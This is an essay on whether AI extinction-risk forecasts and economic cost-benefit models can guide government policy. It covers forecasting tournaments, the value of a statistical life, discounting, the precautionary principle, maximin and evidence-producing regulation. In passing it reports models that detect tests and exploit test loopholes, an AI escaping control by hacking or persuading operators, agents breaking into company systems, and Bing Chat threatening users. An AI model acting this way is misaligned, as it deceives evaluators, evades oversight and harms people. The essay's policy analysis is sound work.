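Narayanan and Kapoor argue on grounds of political legitimacy that a liberal democracy may not restrict its citizens because of a disputed belief that someone could reasonably reject. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Companies and users would lose something of value, so the government would owe them an explanation, even though someone who merely publishes a forecast owes nobody one. A forecast of 3% is not much of an explanation if the forecasters can't say how they arrived at it.

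This is the most persuasive part of their case, and it doesn't depend on whether the estimates are too high or too low. But it applies most strongly to bans and licences, and much less to paying for research or testing, which restrict nobody directly. A government can also explain a policy without giving a probability. A minister who wanted AI companies to report accidents could point to the agents that broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and reasonable people would find that hard to dismiss whatever they thought about extinction. The people who would die if the warnings proved right can also ask their government for its reasons.

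### The replies

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus and used to work for the institute that ran the tournament, answered that numerical estimates are useful even when no reference class exists. People make claims about the future anyway, and words such as "unlikely" or "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Giving a number commits the speaker to a claim that others can examine. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make quantitative claims without giving the quantities. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but they don't say by how much.

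Putting a number on a risk makes mistakes in reasoning easier to spot, as one of Hickman's examples shows, partly by accident. A sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million is asked to imagine that a cyber attack using AI shuts down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic had thought only 1% likely. Hickman has the sceptic's estimate jump to one in a thousand. But under the rules of probability, someone who gave the attack a 1% chance can multiply their estimate by at most a hundred on seeing it, which makes one in ten thousand. If the sceptic had just called the risk "low", nobody could have spotted the mistake.

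Numbers don't always make communication clearer, though. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, who described a 15% chance of doom as optimistic. They would use that word only for a probability about a thousand times smaller.

Hickman's best evidence that forecasts can be useful comes from the war in Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, when commentators were still publishing confident articles about why Russia would not invade, the Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion at 34%. The estimate was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A government that followed the forecast would have had useful warning. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters do well on events of this kind. Forecasters could watch troop movements and draw on earlier wars, and they found out within weeks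 whether Russia would invade. It's harder to say what the corresponding signs of extinction would be, although Hickman thinks identifying them is a large part of what forecasting is for.

In a comment questioning the essay's conclusion, Aryeh Englander argues that if the forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody can be confident that the risk is low either, or that restrictions are unnecessary and would make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander asks whether governments should also check that their policies do some good if the risk is high.

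Englander is right about this. The essay's argument undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm, and a government that rejected the 10% figure and then acted as though the true one were known to be 0.01% would be making the error that the essay warns against. Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, because a state that is unsure should leave people free and because the benefits a restriction would destroy are more certain than the harm it would prevent. That is a respectable political position, but it is no longer a claim about what the evidence shows.

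Other readers of the essay argued that officials can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them, because some measures help if the danger is real and do harm if it isn't. A government that delays a valuable medical model for another six months of testing has treated the danger as large enough to justify the wait, while one that allows the release has treated the danger as too small or the testing as too ineffective. On this view, officials can choose only whether to write down the weight they give the danger, so that others can criticise it. The argument is sound but limited. A single decision reveals very little, because it is usually consistent with a wide range of probabilities and ministers may have had reasons unrelated to risk, such as doubting that they could enforce the delay.

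### What the missed forecasts of AI progress show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, providing evidence of the forecasters' accuracy that Narayanan and Kapoor did not have in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

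Later forecasts have the same flaw. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the order of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award, in about 2054. Todd, who had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94%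 by September.

It is tempting to infer that the superforecasters' 0.38% must be too low as well. Extinction by 2100 requires that someone builds sufficiently powerful AI by then and that this AI goes on to kill everyone, so the forecast is the product of two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction, given powerful AI)

A hypothetical forecaster who gave powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving this century, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it did, would put the risk at 0.4%. If rapid progress raised the first figure to nearly 100%, the forecast would still rise only to about 1%. Better news about capabilities alone could lift the superforecasters' median to the experts' 3% only if the superforecasters had started with less than about a one-in-eight chance of powerful AI arriving this century. Otherwise the disagreement is about how likely powerful AI is to cause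 extinction, and a mathematics benchmark provides little evidence about that. Faster progress could raise that likelihood too, by leaving less time to solve alignment, but showing this takes a further argument beyond the benchmark scores.

The tournament's data also support this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their views on long-term risks and found no significant correlation, so neither the more worried nor the less worried participants can claim to be the better forecasters. This isn't conclusive, because the accuracy score covered everything from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and accuracy on AI questions alone might be correlated with views on risk.

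In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who wanted to rely on the tournament should prefer the superforecasters' estimate, because earlier research had found trained forecasters to be better than specialists. But on the questions that have since been settled, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. A government that found their 0.38% estimate reassuring because of their reputation should now find it less so.

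Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this point. They made errors about what AI can do, but were better at judging how quickly it would change the world outside the laboratory. Extinction would be the most extreme such change, so this is mildly reassuring about the later steps of the argument. The reassurance is limited because a system that had escaped control would not have to wait for companies to adopt it.

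### Forecasts that a minister could use

Even a trustworthy estimate of the risk would not show how far a given measure would reduce it, which is what a minister most needs to know. Every estimate includes a guess about what governments will do. Williams explicitly assumed that they would do nothing. If someone puts the risk at 1% because they expect strict regulation, their estimate is not a reason to do without it. A government that regulated less because of that estimate would remove one of the reasons it was low.

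Conditional forecasts are meant to address this by estimating how likely an outcome is with and without a certain policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains why the comparison can mislead. Governments might adopt licensing only after a frightening accident, and then the world would look more dangerous with licensing than without it, even if licensing helped. To isolate the effect of the policy, a forecaster has to hold the other causes fixed.

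AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and they could work through thousands of such combinations cheaply. But they did markedly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. The institute is now testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can't rerun real events this way, so success in the game would be only indirect evidence that such forecasts could guide a decision about licensing.

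Forecasts of nearer milestones are better founded than estimates of extinction risk, because events settle them within a few years and forecasters can build up a record on closely related questions. Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts. A government could use them to decide when to have inspectors trained or legislation drafted, but it would need to allow for the errors that Todd describes. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. On the forecasters' recent record, a ministry that planned to be ready by their median date would have been late.

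## Does a small probability of extinction justify large costs?

Cost-benefit analysis weighs what a measure costs against the harm it should prevent. Crispin Hull's *Weakness of economics of extinction*, a newspaper column from July 2026, uses burglary as an example. If a household has a 5% chance each year of losing $100,000, its expected cost (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $5,000 a year, so it gains by spending $2,000 to remove the danger. A government could make the same calculation for extinction, using any of the disputed probabilities from surveys and forecasters, if it could put a figure on the loss. Hull doubts that it can, because nobody would be left to repair the damage, which in theory makes both the loss and the price worth paying to avoid it infinite.

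Economists who have calculated how much to spend on reducing extinction risk mostly get finite amounts. Their results make a good case for cheap precautions even when the probability of extinction is small. The case for expensive precautions is much less certain, because it depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

### Putting a value on survival

Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian government, set out the standard approach in a lecture that appears as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists measure welfare by adding up wellbeing over time:

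W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is what people consume at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing they get from it, and e^(−ρt) discounts later wellbeing at rate ρ. The integral adds up the whole future, and E averages over possible futures, weighted by probability. The survival term S_t is 1 while humanity exists and permanently 0 after extinction. In a depression or a war, consumption drops for some years and then recovers, but extinction sets every later term to zero, which is why Leigh treats it as a different kind of loss from even a very deep recession. The total can still be finite, because discounting usually shrinks the distant future until it adds almost nothing.

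Officials price the lives of people now alive using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Economists estimate this from the prices of smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and surveys. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

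American agencies use figures of about that size. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a figure of $10 million to a 1% risk of dying because of AI. Removing that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual GDP per head of about $85,000. The payment protects all the years a person has left, so Jones spreads it over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, which comes to 5–10% of income a year.

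The sum is smaller when the protection is only partial. If money can remove at most half of the risk, no one should pay more than $50,000. A programme that removes a twentieth of the risk is worth $5,000, and one that doesn't work is worth nothing, however severe the danger is.

The value people place on avoiding small risks to their own lives may not apply to a risk of everyone dying. People can't pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large, because they run out of money. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each further dollar people give up hurts more. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that a worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to survive. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept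 the same risk to everyone at once, because extinction leaves no survivors to have children. This suggests that $10 million per person understates the loss, but nobody knows by how much.

### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who decides how much to spend over one period to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of it. The risk that remains is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, x is spending, and α is how well the spending works. In the baseline, the period lasts ten years, δ₀ is 1%, and half of that is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People give no weight to future generations, and the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by about $56,000.

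In a quick argument for spending at least 1% of GDP a year, Jones multiplies three guesses that he considers cautious: raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption. That gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP. His full model gives 15.8% of GDP a year in the baseline. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. (Leigh's lecture mistakenly gives this average, as "above 8 per cent", for the baseline.) The best level was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

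These percentages are inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life they start from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the baseline, it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even 1% of GDP a year would cost about $8,500 per person over the decade, for a reduction worth roughly $3,300. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones values a life in years of consumption but measures spending against ten years of income, which makes life look ten times too valuable. With consistent units, the 1.8% in the quick argument becomes 0.18%. Jones repeats the 1% conclusion in the abstract of the published chapter.

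The $100,000 figure doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the model. But to justify spending 1% of GDP a year for selfish reasons alone, the risk would have to be about 2.5% over the decade, or the spending would have to be about 2.5 times as effective as the baseline assumes. Both are plausible. Spending may well be more effective than that at first, since a neglected problem usually has some cheap, useful work left to do.

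### What ordinary government rules would fund

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) list measures that the American government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and put their total cost below $400 billion over ten years. They judge that together these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

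With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount this benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance, as if all the costs came at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations were ignored.

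The argument's weak point is its assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is still a judgement. It implies about twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline does. The two estimates cover different dangers, but a gap that size shows how little anyone knows about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

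The package also has less to do with AI than its headline figure suggests. Of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, up to $10 billion is for work on AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for defence against pandemics, which would help if someone used AI to design a pathogen but would do little about an AI system that escaped control in some other way.

The same calculation gives different results for different countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so a British government that counted only British lives would value the same reduction in risk at about $130 billion and refuse to pay $400 billion for it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries split the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them. Leigh explains that this rarely happens without an agreement, because every country benefits when one of them makes AI safer, so each has a reason to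 wait for the others. Similarly, a company keeps most of the profit from a more capable model but bears only a very small share of the risk, so a company that correctly followed its own interests would spend too little on safety. This gives governments a reason to step in even if every executive is honest about the danger.

### Giving up AI, or delaying it

Unlike spending on safety, a ban would give up the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, people keep control of the economy, which grows at 1.75% a year with no risk from AI. In the other, AI takes over the economy. If it is aligned, growth rises to 30% a year, and if it isn't, everyone dies at once. They ask how high a chance of extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for that growth.

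The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. If θ is 1.5, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however wealthy people become, and the planner would accept only 0.28%. At 2, the figure is about 0.001%. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of how individuals behave put θ above 1.

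The tolerable risk of 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption. The model sets wellbeing at zero at the level of consumption below which people die, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. This puts their wellbeing so close to the model's maximum that growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same formulas would give a tolerable risk of about 6%. The conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone builds it is therefore much less firm than such a precise figure suggests.

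Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up a quarter of all consumption every year to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. The calculation assumes that this spending removes the danger completely, so the result is an upper limit on what a real programme could be worth.

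The case for building AI would be stronger if AI also improved medicine. Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also made them live longer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises Jones as finding that explosive growth outweighs the risk of extinction only if people value extra consumption almost as much once they are richer, or expect to live much longer. It also describes research in which faster technological progress reduces the total risk, because protective technology arrives sooner. That argument holds only if safety keeps pace with capability, and Leigh's point about companies is a reason to doubt that it would.

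Delaying advanced AI would sacrifice much less than giving it up for good. Shulman and Thornley cite projections that about 6.45% of Americans will die of ordinary causes over the next decade, or roughly 0.65% a year. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, about 0.32% of the population would die because of a year's delay. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.32 percentage points. This calculation leaves out lost economic growth. It also treats all deaths alike, although ordinary causes mostly kill old people and extinction would take everyone's remaining years, including children's.

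The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe above which a measure is worth its cost. The table gives it for four measures, assuming each removes a tenth of the extinction risk over the coming decade. The first three rows follow Shulman and Thornley's cautious rules, which value a life at $7 million and discount at 7%, and count only American lives.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in extinction risk that repays it | Break-even probability if it removes a tenth of the risk |
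|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and governance | $10 billion | 0.0009 points | 0.009% |
| Shulman and Thornley's whole package | $400 billion | 0.034 points | 0.34% |
| 1% of American GDP a year for ten years | $2.8 trillion | 0.24 points | 2.4% |
| A year's delay to AI that would halve the death rate | 0.32% of the population | 0.32 points | 3.2% |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, comes to about 0.05% a decade. Research is the only measure in the table that this justifies. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade, which is just enough to justify the whole package. The last two measures need a probability closer to the 10% that Hinton and Hubinger have mentioned. The break-even probabilities rise if the measures work less well. Research that removed only a thousandth of the risk would need a probability of nearly 0.9% to break even, and a delay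 that rival countries ignored might remove no risk at all.

### Future people and the discount rate

The calculations so far have mostly covered people now alive. Leigh describes two views about people who might live later, both from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed.

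Counting even one future generation triples the value of survival in one version of Jones's model. That generation is as big as the present population, and each newborn's life counts for twice the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old. Including it would cut every break-even probability in the first three rows of the table to a third.

Counting everyone who might ever live produces absurd results. Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each of the roughly 100 billion who have lived so far. If they all counted equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth 100 billion lives, which would justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots". A government that followed it would pay scientists in risky fields to do other work, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical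 care to fund these measures. Voters would remove such a government from office. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit rules, and add projects such as refuges for survivors only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

A government could also give future people some weight without letting their interests alone determine the decision, as Jones does with one generation. How much weight to give them is an ethical and political choice that an economic model cannot settle.

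Discounting future benefits is one way to keep the distant future from dominating a cost-benefit analysis. It makes sense for money, which earns a return and matters less to richer people, but it can be grotesque when applied to lives. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. The choice of rate matters less for a danger expected within ten years, because even Shulman and Thornley's 7% rate only halves the benefit of preventing it.

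Leigh's claim that a lower discount rate makes extinction risk matter more holds when the choice is how much to spend on safety, but it can fail when the choice is whether to build the technology at all. With θ at 1, lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the risk of immediate extinction that the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept from 45% to 88%, because a more patient planner also cares more about wealth in the distant future. A lower rate has the opposite effect if extinction comes later. With θ at 1.5 and a 3% rate, the planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At 0.2%, it would have to come more than 3,500 years after.

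### Could tiny probabilities swallow the whole budget?

If a large enough loss can justify any expense, a government could end up spending everything on disasters that will almost certainly never happen. Weitzman (2009) stated this problem mathematically in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and called it the "dismal theorem".

Larger disasters are normally less likely than smaller ones, so how much weight they deserve depends on whether the probability falls faster than the harm grows. On a bell curve, the probability falls very fast. But someone estimating the curve's width from limited data can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks. Allowing for that doubt gives the curve "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than on an ordinary bell curve. Weitzman proved that under these conditions, unless something limits how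 bad a disaster can be, there is no limit to how much a risk-averse society should give up today to be sure of a little more in the future.

Nordhaus (2010) gives a simpler version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Let c be what people have left to consume after a disaster. Suppose that as c approaches zero, the probability of each outcome shrinks in proportion to c^k and the harm grows in proportion to c^(1−α), where α measures risk aversion, as θ does above. Their product is c^(k+1−α). If k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, the product stays constant and the expected harm is finite. If k is 1 and α is 3.5, the product is c^(−1.5), which grows fast enough to make the expected harm infinite. Fat tails therefore produce the theorem's result only if they are very fat or people are very averse to risk.

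Nordhaus had already argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions are limited. In the later paper, he imagines an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay that no matter how small the chance of impact, even if it were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies don't behave like that, and Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also notes that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect what a government does. But he still thinks extreme events deserve careful attention, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

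Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that standard climate models depend just as heavily on arbitrary choices about extremes. Modellers take a formula for the damage from mild warming and extend it to temperatures nobody has experienced. Another formula that fits the mild cases equally well can imply much stricter policy. His original paper had already conceded that a modeller can remove the infinity by limiting the loss, but the answer then depends on the limit the modeller chooses.

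Cost-benefit analysis uses the value of a statistical life to limit spending on preventing extinction. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of losing them all is worth only about $2.3 million. Because the total is finite, very unlikely threats can't take over the budget. Hull's infinite price arises only if the government counts an unlimited number of future lives, or treats the end of humanity as infinitely worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

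Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary limits still applies to the $7 million. He thought the figure for the loss of civilisation would presumably be much higher than the figure for an individual life, and that nobody could hope to estimate it more closely than to within about a factor of ten. If the true figure is $70 million, the break-even probability for spending 1% of GDP a year falls from 2.4% to 0.24%, and the AI experts' median estimate would justify the spending.

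## How should a government act when it trusts no probability?

A break-even probability helps a government only if it has some idea whether the true probability is higher or lower. A minister who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the estimates are guesswork has no such idea, but still has to decide about research money, licences and pauses. Most of the decision rules meant to work without a probability still need at least a rough judgement of what is likely, though some need much less than a full cost-benefit analysis does.

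### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

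This is a weak version because it rules out only one excuse for inaction. If the principle covered AI, a government could not refuse to require licences for developers merely because nobody had proved the danger, but it could still refuse because licensing would cost too much or achieve too little. The condition that measures be cost-effective also brings back part of the original problem, since officials can't judge cost-effectiveness without some idea of how much a measure would reduce the risk.

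Strong versions of the precautionary principle demand action and shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and requires those who want to carry on the activity to prove their case. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before building it. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, Winter and Bullock (2026) object that such a rule would forbid the most powerful AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology carries risks.

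Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Strict testing of medicines keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. A regulator who must avoid any unproven risk to health can neither approve a new drug nor hold it back. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. With AI, someone who pictures a system escaping control will think the principle requires stopping, while someone who pictures the diseases AI might cure will think it requires continuing.

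Sunstein thought governments should still consider worst cases, but he proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Under it, regulators would identify the worst outcome of each option and give special weight to avoiding the very worst, while also considering what avoiding it would cost and how much worse it is than the other options' worst outcomes. This rule can quite easily justify a cheap testing programme, but it gives less support to a ban, which has large costs and may have a catastrophic worst case of its own.

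### Choosing the least bad worst case

Sunstein's rule is a softened form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. This table uses invented scores of 0 for extinction, 60 for life without advanced AI, and 100 for life with all of AI's benefits.

| Option | Advanced AI is easy to control | Nobody can control advanced AI | Careful developers could control it, but a reckless rival builds it first if they pause |
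|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If only the first two columns are possible, a government following maximin would pause, because the worst outcome is 60 with a pause and 0 without one. In the third column, a pause leads to extinction through a less careful rival. If that column is also possible, both options have a worst outcome of 0 and tie under maximin.

The government could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, but the result would depend on how officials list the same possibilities. The second-worst outcome is 80 for continuing and 60 for pausing, so this rule favors continuing. If an official splits the middle column in two, according to whether the uncontrollable system escapes by hacking or by persuading its operators, continuing has two outcomes that score 0. Its second-worst outcome is then also extinction, and the rule favors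 pausing.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting an idea of John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when nobody can have reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that people could not accept. The outcomes considered must also be realistic. AI meets the first condition and arguably the third. On the second, it is very much in dispute whether people would care little about cures and wealth, and a pause that a rival can defeat guarantees no minimum.

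Gardiner's demand for realism would let a government remove far-fetched columns, but deciding which ones are far-fetched already takes a rough judgement of probability. Winter and Bullock think the rival's column has to stay, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They add that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so refusing it could be catastrophic even without a rival. A government that wanted maximin to support a pause would therefore need to remove the rival's column in practice, through an international agreement it could enforce. Until then, it has to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

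For this kind of uncertainty, Winter and Bullock prefer a rule of thumb, which they admit is rough, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. It is a particularly poor guide to extinction, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived. The record would be just as reassuring if past risks had been large and humanity had been lucky.

### The evidence dilemma

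Governments could also respond to uncertainty by waiting for better evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call the problem with waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new capabilities quickly, while evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

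Governments that wait for the evidence may not get it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This makes a favourable test result weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and running the same test for longer won't necessarily help.

In September 2024, during the fight over the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that governments should wait for evidence that meets a high standard before adopting the most far-reaching laws, or "highly committal policy", because a law that misunderstands the risk may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people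 can already do with existing tools such as search engines. Restricting a chatbot achieves little if a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions in a library.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof favours risks that are easy to study. Companies choose what evidence to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Evidence can also be missing because a disaster has no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

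Casper and colleagues also point to industries that exploited demands for proof. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen academics had ties to AI or technology companies that the academics' article did not list.

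Those ties are a reason to check the academics' argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was casting doubt on good evidence, whereas the evidence that AI could cause extinction is thin. The tobacco history shows that companies will misuse a demand for proof, which gives governments reason to be wary when those companies also control the data, but it doesn't show that thin evidence justifies a ban.

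#### Rules that produce evidence

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from requiring companies to disclose information.

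They list fifteen measures of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, report serious incidents, and document their computing power and shutdown procedures. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to match the best. By February 2025, Britain had adopted only one of the fifteen, a government institute to study the risks.

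Without compulsory disclosure, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in court. A company that investigates thoroughly creates evidence against itself, which it could avoid by not looking. Requiring every developer to investigate and keep records would remove that advantage.

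Bommasani and colleagues also ask for more transparency, testing before release and reports of harm afterwards, and they think a register of capable models might help. The two groups differ mainly over imperfect rules. Bommasani and colleagues complain that no solid evidence supports the computing-power thresholds that determine which models a law covers, and they want more study of the criteria. Casper and colleagues would use a crude threshold now, because a company wrongly covered by a process rule would only have to do some unnecessary paperwork.

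Casper and colleagues make the stronger case on registration and incident reports. They are less clearly right about a three-month outside assessment that must finish before release, because it delays a product much as a licence would. Some worry that information will lead to stricter laws later, and they reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as the advocates of evidence-based policy want.

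Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests another way to produce evidence. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers have no special knowledge of extinction and could not compensate anyone for it, but the exercise could show how much damage a large, survivable AI accident would do and who would have to pay for it.

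### Measures worth having even if the risk is negligible

Governments can also look for measures that would be worth their cost whatever the probability turned out to be. Such measures would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, of helping even if the danger is negligible, and Aryeh Englander's, of helping if it is great. A little algebra shows how to find them. Let B be a measure's everyday benefits, C its cost, p the probability of catastrophe, and R the value of what the measure would do about the catastrophe if it were certain to come. The net benefit is

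B − C + pR

R is negative if the measure makes matters worse. The net benefit changes linearly with p, so a measure with a positive net benefit at both p = 0 and p = 1 has one at every probability in between. Suppose a programme of cyber defences costs 10 and saves 12 in losses to ordinary criminals. Its net benefit is 2 when p is zero, and it stays positive at every other probability as long as the programme doesn't increase the danger from AI. A government can therefore adopt the programme without settling the argument about extinction.

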